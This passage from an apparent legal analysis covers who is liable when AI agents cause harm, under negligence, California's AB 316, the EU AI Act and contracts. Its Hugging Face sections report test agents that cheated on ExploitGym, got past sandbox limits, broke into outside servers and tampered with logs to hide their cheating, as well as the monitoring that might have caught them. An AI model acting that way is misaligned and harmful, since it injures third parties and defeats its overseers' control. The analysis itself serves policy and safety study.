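Whether reasonable care requires the check depends on details that a court might easily overlook. If the check also stops 1% of the correct actions, and releasing each one takes $15 of staff time, the false alarms add nearly $30,000 to its cost. The total burden is then about $60,000, which is more than the losses the check prevents, so reasonable care no longer requires it. A shop with half as many actions would prevent only $28,000 of losses with the same $30,000 check, so it could lawfully do without it, although each of its customers runs the same risk. A builder that can add the check once for a thousand shops has a far stronger reason to do so. This is why Herbosch describes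 the developer as generally the "least cost avoider", the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply. For checks that depend on the shop's own rules, such as its refund limits, the shop or the agent builder may be better placed.

American juries usually hear about a "reasonable person" rather than a formula, and few companies know their fault rate this precisely. The test still shows what evidence matters. A shop that has measured its agent's errors and priced a remedy can defend its decision with evidence rather than a guess.

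### Losses that remain after reasonable care

After the shop buys the check, customers still lose $24,000 a year. If a second check would cost $20,000 and prevent $12,000 of those losses, the shop doesn't have to buy it. If the shop has been careful in other respects, it owes nothing in negligence for the 60 remaining errors.

The lawyer Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises this problem for agents in general. If reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties, negligence may be the wrong framework for the harm that remains. Herbosch largely agrees. He would hold developers strictly liable for harm their agents cause, with two exceptions. The first is harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice. The second is harm from agents whose benefits go largely to the wider public, where he would spread the cost across society, perhaps through compulsory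 insurance. He argues that current law gives developers too little reason to improve their agents and can leave a blameless victim with the whole loss.

One reply is that careful drivers injure people too, and the law often leaves the injured to bear those losses themselves. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern the foundation models on which many agents run, focusing mainly on physical injury.

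Negligence already gives the shop the right incentive to buy the first check, but no reason to look for a better one. If a court would accept the existing check as reasonable, the shop saves nothing by inventing a cheaper check that catches 95% of faults. A court also usually won't ask whether the shop should run 200,000 actions rather than 100,000, although this affects the losses as much as the fault rate does. Strict liability would make the shop count the remaining $24,000 in both decisions. The objection to negligence is therefore strongest for agents that work in large numbers and harm people who never chose to deal with them.

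### When losses are rare and huge

The cost-benefit test works well for 200 small errors a year because the shop can count them. Suppose each action also has a one in 100 million chance of causing a $10 million disaster. At 200,000 actions a year, the shop would on average have one disaster every 500 years and lose $20,000 a year. Under the test, it wouldn't have to buy a safeguard that costs $30,000 a year, even one that would prevent every disaster.

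But if the true probability is one in ten million, the average loss is $200,000 and the safeguard is clearly required. The shop can't tell which figure is right. To be 95% confident that the probability is below one in ten million, it would need about 30 million actions without a disaster, which would take 150 years. Testing can speed this up, but only if the tests resemble whatever eventually goes wrong. When nobody can estimate the probability to within a factor of ten, the formula's answer depends on which probability one assumes.

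Liability deters a business less when the possible loss exceeds what it can pay. A shop with $1 million in assets can't pay $10 million. If a loss that large has a 2% chance of happening each year, the shop's own average exposure is only $20,000 a year, so it saves money by skipping a $30,000 safeguard that the law requires.

If 5,000 similar shops use the same model, even the lower probability means ten disasters a year, or $100 million in losses. Each shop can reasonably ignore such a remote risk, but the developer can expect disasters every year. One faulty update could also cause many of them in the same week. A court that examines only one shop's case will miss this, which is a good reason to judge the developer's care across all its customers. It is also a reason to have rules for the worst harms that apply before anyone gets hurt, rather than rely on negligence alone.

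### What California's AB 316 removes

Since Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) took effect on 1 January 2026, California has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The wording covers the developer, the agent builder and the shop, so under this law the shop in the scald case could not argue that the agent came up with the advice by itself.

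The law doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The customer still has to prove negligence or some other claim, and defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The shop could show that it had tested the agent on hundreds of reports of faulty kettles, or that a faulty plug caused the injury rather than the leak. It could also present evidence that someone else was at fault, such as a developer that concealed poor test results. The statute refers to the fault of "any other person or entity", and it would be odd if that phrase let a jury assign a share of the blame to the software, because the statute's previous sentence rules out blaming it.

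California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), as introduced that January, contained the ban but didn't mention other defences or cover people who only modified AI. A court might have read it as stopping a company from arguing that a harm was unforeseeable. Amendments on 2 September added the exceptions to clarify which defences and evidence remained, according to a legislative analysis by the California Legislature.

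Under AB 316, a company can't defend itself by arguing that its agent acted autonomously, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. A good lawyer can turn much of the first argument into the second. But the second requires evidence about what the company knew, tested and could have prevented, so the law usefully shifts the dispute from the nature of the software to the conduct of the people behind it.

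### The EU AI Act's provider and deployer duties

A court can use official rules to decide more precisely what those people should have done. Breaking a binding safety rule is usually strong evidence of carelessness. Voluntary guidance carries less weight, but a claimant can use it to show that a precaution was well known and practical. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases, tugboat owners were held liable for failing to carry working radios that could have received storm warnings, even though most of the industry did not carry them.

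The EU's AI Act is binding, but its detailed duties cover only systems it calls high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit and running safety components in transport. An agent that only handles kettle refunds is not on the list.

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider may be the agent builder, the developer or a business that commissions its own agent. The provider's column below draws on Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The deployer's column draws on AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*.

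| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Has the system assessed against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system where required | Chooses competent, trained people to oversee the system, and informs workers if it is for the workplace |
| During use | Monitors how the system performs, following a written plan | Follows the provider's instructions, monitors the system and makes sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
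| Records | Keeps the automatic logs it controls | Keeps the automatic logs it controls for at least six months |
| When a risk appears | Corrects the system and informs others as required | Suspends the system and informs the provider or distributor and the authorities |

Deployers must also tell people when certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring, make decisions about them or help to make them.

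Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer can become a provider without building anything if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that stays high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the shop uses its refund agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, it takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, because hiring is a high-risk use. A small shop is very unlikely to have the expertise for that.

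The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new one. Amendments made in 2026 specify that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers can say so in their standard terms, and many probably will. A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models or tools to agree in writing on the help the provider needs. But a shop that has ignored its supplier's terms is in a poor position to ask for such an agreement and should use a product made for hiring instead.

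CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, notes that the intended purpose and risk category of general-purpose agents can be difficult to discern. A manager can use a one-sentence request to have an office agent rank ten applicants, without any technical change or company decision. It is unclear whether one such request changes the system's purpose. The company can avoid the question by blocking that kind of task.

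None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was signed on 8 July and amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

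### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched guidance specifically for agents in January 2026. It covers refund agents as well as hiring tools. After feedback from more than 60 companies, the agency published a revised version in May, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The guidance has four parts.

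The first is to assess and limit the risks before deployment. IMDA separates what an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, from how much it decides for itself, which depends on its instructions and human involvement. The refund agent may decide freely whether a kettle is faulty, but a $50 cap keeps the consequences small. Companies should also consider whether an action is reversible, how complex the system is and whether it relies on outside suppliers. They can then restrict the agent's access and give it its own identity so they can trace what it did.

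IMDA's second aim is to make people "meaningfully accountable". A company should settle in advance who is responsible for what, both among its own staff and with its suppliers. It should require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent when there are many, and warns that they tend to trust software too readily. The revised version therefore recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If the shop's reviewer approves 400 refunds in an hour and rejects none, the reviewer probably isn't checking them properly.

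The third part covers technical controls. Before launch, companies should test whether an agent completes its tasks accurately, follows company policy and uses its tools properly. They should then introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it. IMDA distinguishes controls built into the system's structure or rules, such as a $50 cap in the payment service, from those that exist only in the agent's written instructions. The revised version also recommends procedures for managing changes, because a small change to a complex system can have outsized effects.

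Finally, the people who use agents should know what an agent can do, what data it can reach and what they are responsible for. Employees may also need training to supervise it, and practice to keep up the skills it replaces. This makes sense for staff but is much less convincing for a customer in a chat window, who can't see the agent's settings and shouldn't become responsible for its errors by reading a notice.

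IMDA's advice is sensible and fairly complete, but it leaves open the hard question of how much care is enough. IMDA recommends that the shop test its agent, but doesn't say whether one fault in a thousand is acceptable or how much the shop should spend to reduce that rate. The shop still needs something like the cost-benefit test to decide. In court, the framework would be most useful to a customer who claimed that the shop had skipped a recommended precaution altogether, because the shop could hardly argue that nobody had thought of it.

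### NIST and the Stop Rogue AI Act

The United States has no binding federal counterpart. Its main source of technical guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and was published in 2023, before agents became widespread.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in Congress, would have NIST write standards specifically for agents. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed it after several incidents in which agents under test took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, NIST would have a year from enactment to publish standards and guidelines on secure deployment. They would cover how to evaluate an agent's security and reliability, verify its actions continuously, and produce tamper-proof logs.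 Organisations would also keep an up-to-date, machine-readable inventory of all their agents.

Even if the bill passed, the standards would remain voluntary for most organisations. Federal civilian agencies would apply them in their security programmes, however, and the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Large software suppliers often sell to the government, so the products the kettle shop rents might also meet the standards. The standards could influence negligence claims too, since an agent builder that keeps tamper-proof logs for its federal customers would struggle to explain why it couldn't offer them to a shop. But Axios reports that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress, and American officials were urging other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach the week the bill appeared.

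## When the law requires intent and no person intended the harm

A customer who sues for negligence doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to cause harm, but laws against hacking usually apply only to people who break into a computer knowingly or on purpose. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do it, and American lawyers and legislators have since argued about whether anyone broke the law.

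### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from pursuing attacks, to find out the most they could do. The agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with each other, but they found ways to do both, and some looked for answers on other companies' systems.

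A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents already had the right answer, which they had found by cheating. They carried on because they wrongly inferred that the grading software would also check how they had found it, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

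The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, along with login details for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also used four accounts on other services and reached deep into OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

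Chris Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped investigate the incident. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his testimony of 30 September that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them joined an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter added that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

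The dates matter legally because they show what people knew and when. All the dates below come from OpenAI except 13 July. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) gives that date, along with a count of more than 17,600 automated attacks.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
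| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security staff open an incident and then repair the affected system, without grasping what the message board meant; testing later resumes |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
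| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full findings; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signs should have prompted a faster response. It already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. It has also begun isolating test systems more strictly and written clearer rules on who can stop a run. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to go further by sharing the details of the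 attack and providing $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. One of its central offences is to "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Another covers damage, with heavier penalties if the intruder caused it recklessly than if they merely happened to cause it. Both versions of the damage offence still require the intruder to have entered the computer intentionally, so someone who recklessly risks an intrusion without intending one falls outside these offences.

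The Act also lets victims sue, generally if they have lost at least $5,000. But they must prove the same violation, including intent, and Congress expressly excluded claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face therefore couldn't win under the Act just by showing that OpenAI had built or tested its agents badly.

Suppose OpenAI had given the same test to an employee, who got stuck, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers, and wrote in a notebook, "This is arguably unauthorized." The employee would very probably have committed a crime. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers it certain that a human who knowingly did this would break the Act. OpenAI might be guilty too, because federal courts generally hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, even against its instructions. OpenAI could still argue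 that an employee who cheats on a test isn't acting for the company's benefit.

One agent's reasoning included those four words. Another agent noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then carried on after a third posted "GO" on the message board. In a human, this would be strong evidence of a guilty mind. But corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (scienter is the legal term for guilty knowledge), and an AI system has no intent in the conventional criminal sense. If no employee intended the intrusion, a prosecutor has no intent to attribute to the company.

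According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. The security expert Marcus Hutchins similarly says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that breaking into a website is an offence only if the hacker does it knowingly.

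A person who tells an agent to break into a hospital's server intends the break-in and is as guilty as someone who uses any other program to do it. The gap in the law arises when the person's instructions were lawful and the agent came up with the unlawful method, as in Mukherjee and Chang's example of the copied reports.

A court could avoid the difficulty by asking whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "fictive approach" and objects that agents may act too differently from humans for the comparison to work. The Hugging Face incident supports the objection. Hundreds of agents shared the work, others refused to join in, and at least one acted to stop a transfer of private data. A jury might compare them to a single burglar, a gang of 700 or a company whose staff disagreed, and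 each comparison could lead to a different verdict. The essay argues instead for placing legal duties on the agents themselves, much as O'Keefe and colleagues propose.

### Whether repeated incidents make the next one knowing

A company can plausibly say that nobody expected the first incident, but that claim becomes less believable with each new one. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that soon after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar tests. By the end of September, Roll Call had reported that AI companies had disclosed several cases, some involving government websites. A developer that now repeats such a test in the same way already knows a good deal about what could happen.

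This argument is stronger because about 7% of OpenAI's agents took part in the intrusion. If a company launched another 10,000 under identical conditions, it could hardly claim to be surprised when some of them attacked an outsider. But the 700 agents were working together, so they count as one incident and don't establish how often a new test would go wrong. In criminal law, people usually know that something will happen only if they are practically certain of it. Being aware of a serious risk is recklessness, which isn't enough for intentional access under the Act.

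Companies also rarely continue exactly as before. After the outage in early July, OpenAI closed a known security hole, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the affected system before resuming the tests. The repair was inadequate, but someone who tries to prevent an intrusion and fails hasn't intended it. The argument from repetition is therefore much stronger against a company that changes nothing.

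It can also be hard to establish what a company knew. At OpenAI, one team had seen the message board in May, but the people who led the response in July didn't understand its significance. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the bank's knowledge. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' states of mind into a criminal intention that no single employee had. The agents' written reasoning raises a further problem because it was stored on OpenAI's computers, but nobody read it in time.

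A company can't always escape liability by not looking at its logs. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that someone who believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. The rule would apply to a developer that switched off its monitoring because it feared what it would find, but not to one that neglected to switch it on.

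### Suing for carelessness instead

In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. OpenAI has already published much of the evidence for such a claim. After the incident, it tested how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. OpenAI had already built those protections and the monitoring software, so using them would probably have been a small burden compared with the harm.

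OpenAI's best reply is that some safeguards would have spoiled the test, because testers learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to. That is a good reason to remove the refusals but not to go without monitoring, since staff can watch an agent and stop it when it strays without making it less capable. American courts generally don't let claimants prove carelessness by citing repairs a company made after an accident, so Hugging Face would do better to rely on the safeguards OpenAI already had in July than on the ones it added later.

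Hugging Face presumably spent money on investigating the intrusion, replacing login details and reassuring customers. The harder problem is that much of this would be pure economic loss. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its servers, but courts may disagree, as the insurance cases about lost data show. Ohm told Liu that existing state and federal laws might cover the incident but would produce "a lot of confusing case law".

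### *LASST v. OpenAI*

The first lawsuit relies on California's hacking law. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused others to access them. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant".

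This wording fits the facts better than the federal Act's. A developer whose agents break into a server has arguably caused access to it, even if no employee accessed it directly. But LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that LASST alleges OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The sightings in May support part of this allegation. But the court may require proof that OpenAI knew the agents would enter a particular company's servers, not just that they had reached the internet.

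LASST also cites AB 316, the California law that prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). However, AB 316 doesn't establish that OpenAI had the required knowledge, and it doesn't prevent OpenAI from arguing that it didn't know.

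LASST may also struggle to show it is entitled to sue. California's hacking law gives a claim to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, and AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff". Unless the agents affected its own data, LASST needs another legal basis for its claim, which OpenAI will surely contest. A court could dismiss the case on this ground without ruling on agents or intent.

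The nonprofit is seeking an injunction, not damages. The order would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. The law already forbids this, but with an injunction in place, OpenAI would risk punishment for contempt if it disobeyed and would find it much harder to describe another intrusion as a surprise. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledges that the breach was serious. The case is still at an early stage.

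### The Federal Trade Commission

Ohm told the senators that the Federal Trade Commission could also act, using its power over unfair and deceptive practices. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The agency doesn't have to prove intent. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something important, so a developer that promised careful testing and didn't do it could also face a deception claim.

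The FTC has used its power over unfair practices in this way before. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009, and the agency sued Wyndham for poor security. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed, although Wyndham was itself a victim of the hackers. A company whose own agents did the hacking would have even less ground to object. But the Wyndham hackers stole customers' payment details, whereas the main victim in July was another business. The agency would need to show actual or likely substantial injury to consumers.

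The FTC is investigating possible consumer protection violations by OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed issuing subpoenas to both companies and that it reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had said that people at other AI companies received similar demands. A subpoena doesn't mean that the agency has found a violation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that agents are anything other than tools, so he is unlikely to accept that the software was to blame. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, so a successful case would more likely lead to an order to improve security, with fines for disobeying it.

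### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the September hearing, wants to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. On 1 October, he and Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account of the act's provisions.

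A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against it. Operators, the people and companies who run agents, would be liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute both groups, including for attempts and conspiracies.

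OpenAI would have met the knowledge condition, since it was running the test to find out how well its models could hack. Other leading developers run similar tests, so for them only the question of reasonable safeguards would remain. The bill would then work much like a negligence standard, but with possible prison time, which Murphy has said could apply to executives. Prison is a severe penalty for missing a danger one should have noticed, and legislators usually reserve it for people who at least knew of the danger. The civil half of the bill is easier to defend, because it would let victims recover their losses without proving that a human meant to cause them.

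The rule for operators is less clear. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as making users liable for "reckless deployment", so the reckless party is the person. 葉's summary instead describes the agent as acting recklessly, so a court would have to decide what recklessness means in software. The difference matters to a shop that uses a refund agent, because the shop could avoid reckless deployment by limiting what the agent can access.

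Reports in early October conflicted on whether the senators had formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, still described it as a plan. Its prospects are doubtful, because most of the other Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China. The day before the hearing, the White House announced that AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding".

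### Ohm's proposals

Ohm urged Congress to go further than the bill and impose strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. LaCasse reports that this liability would apply to deployers as well as developers.

Strict liability makes the most sense for these harms. A patient injured when an agent shuts down an emergency room can't have agreed to the risk, and investigating what the developer should have done could take years. But the rule would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because nobody was physically hurt and a platform for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure.

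For ordinary intrusions, Ohm suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent carries out a cyberattack. Victims can already sue under the Act, so the change would matter only if Congress also relaxed the intent requirement and the exclusion for negligently designed software. Both proposals were recommendations to the subcommittee, and Congress has adopted neither.

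### Permission from the user but not from the platform

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns the other half of the offence, access "without authorization". Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. The user logs in to Amazon and asks for something, and the agent finds it and places the order. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued in November 2025 under both the federal Act and California's hacking law. Intent is a much smaller problem here than in the Hugging Face incident, because Perplexity built Comet to do this and kept offering it after Amazon complained.

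Perplexity argues that its agent only does what the user could do and has asked it to do. In its view, if customers may access their own accounts, it makes little difference whether they click the buttons or let software click them. Amazon replies that the account is on its computers and that it can decide which programs may have access.

In March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, issued a preliminary injunction against Comet. She found strong evidence that it entered Amazon customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction later that month while Perplexity appealed. A preliminary injunction depends on who seems likely to win, so Chesney's order didn't settle whether Perplexity had broken the law.

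An earlier Ninth Circuit decision favours Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had allowed another company's software to enter their Facebook accounts. The judges held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had sent the company a written demand to stop. They compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun; the bank doesn't have to let that person in just because the friend consented. The comparison is less persuasive for a shopping agent, because the agent threatens Amazon's control over its customers more than anyone's safety.

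Under *Power Ventures*, a platform's objection counts most when it has told a particular company to stay out of password-protected accounts. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), however, the same court thought collecting data from pages open to everybody probably didn't violate the federal Act. A customer's agent that compares prices on the kettle shop's public website is therefore fairly safe, at least in the western states. An agent builder takes a real risk if it keeps logging in to customers' accounts after the shop has told it to stop.

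An early draft of a bill from Senator Mark Warner, summarised in *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, would give the user's permission more weight. A platform could block a user's agent only if the agent was unregistered or repeatedly enabled malicious activity, or if the user withdrew consent. A platform with its own agent would also have to give competing agents an equivalent interface. In return, companies that provide such agents would have to register with the FTC, act prudently for their users and keep records that users could review in real time. They could not pass a user's authority to another agent without specific consent.

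Under the draft, Amazon could still block an unregistered or malicious agent, but it could no longer exclude one just because Amazon preferred customers to use its own website or assistant. The shop would face the same restriction, with far fewer staff to work out whether an unfamiliar agent was malicious. Warner formally introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI announced the same day that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

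## How contracts and insurance shift the cost of agent errors

When a court orders the kettle shop to compensate a scalded customer, the shop may still recover the money from the agent builder under their contract, or from an insurer. The customer agreed to neither the contract nor the insurance policy, so neither can reduce what the shop owes the customer. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which warns that contracts between businesses and their suppliers "do not bind consumers or regulators".

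Four kinds of contract term matter most. A warranty is a promise that a product meets some standard, such as being fit for its purpose, and the buyer can claim if it doesn't. A liability cap limits the total that one side can owe the other. An exclusion of indirect loss rules out claims for knock-on losses, such as the profits a shop loses while its software is down. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs if it faces a particular kind of claim.

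### What AI companies agree to pay for

Businesses that build on the Claude models accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which give no warranty that the output is accurate or free of errors. The business must judge whether the output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. It must also warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. This warning protects Anthropic better than it protects the business, since Air Canada lost a case over its chatbot's wrong answer even though the chatbot had linked to the correct policy.

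Under the same terms, neither side owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Neither pays for indirect losses, such as lost profits and lost data, so a shop whose agent deletes its sales records might recover nothing. The limits also apply to negligence and strict product liability claims, as far as the law allows. California law, which governs the contract for American customers, doesn't let a company exempt itself from liability for fraud or deliberate injury, but few agent errors involve either.

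Anthropic indemnifies its business customers, without a cap, against claims that their paid use of Claude or its output infringes someone's intellectual property. It makes no such promise about injuries, wrong refunds or deleted files. The intellectual property promise also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining Claude with other companies' technology, which most wrappers do. In return, customers indemnify Anthropic, also without a cap, against claims about the data they supply or about breaches of the usage policy.

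Individuals get less protection under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning anything the software does on the user's behalf, such as operating other programs. Anthropic limits its total liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, so a subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120. The user must also indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from the software's actions, even if the user did nothing wrong. Users agree not to rely on actions without independently confirming their accuracy. This is reasonable for answers, but an action such as sending an email may be complete before the user checks it.

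OpenAI's business customers accept similar limits. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary from a site that tracks companies' contracts, describes a cap of 12 months' fees, an exclusion of indirect loss for both sides, and compulsory arbitration. In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay for shopping with a user's card. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), OpenAI states in the wallet's terms that it isn't the seller and doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it.

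Liability caps are normal for online services, and ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* counts them on 285 of the 352 platforms it follows. But a cap based on fees suits an agent less well than a word processor. When a word processor fails, the buyer mostly loses the use of it, and the fee roughly reflects what that use is worth. An agent with access to a payment account can lose the buyer many times its annual fee in an afternoon.

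### Who pays for a $500,000 loss

Suppose the shop pays an agent builder $60,000 a year. (The figures here are invented.) The agent tells a customer to keep using a leaking kettle, the customer is severely burned, and a court orders the shop to pay $500,000. An arbitrator then finds that the builder broke its contract by removing a safety check, but the contract caps the builder's liability at one year's fees. The shop has general liability insurance, which normally covers injuries to customers, but the insurer added an exclusion for generative AI at the last renewal.

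The shop recovers $60,000 from the builder and pays the other $440,000 itself. Each row after the first in this table changes one thing about that starting case and excludes legal costs.

| Change | Shop pays | Agent builder pays | Insurer pays | Customer goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting case) | $440,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The contract excludes indirect loss, and the arbitrator puts the shop's payment in that category | $500,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
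| The cap is three years' fees | $320,000 | $180,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The builder gives an uncapped indemnity for injury claims | $0 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The policy has no AI exclusion | $0 | $60,000 | $440,000 | $0 |
| The shop has only $200,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $240,000 |

Tripling the cap still leaves the shop with most of the loss. Removing the insurance exclusion helps the shop far more, because the insurer pays the customer. The insurer then usually takes over the shop's claim against the builder. The indemnity helps the shop just as much, but only if the builder has $500,000.

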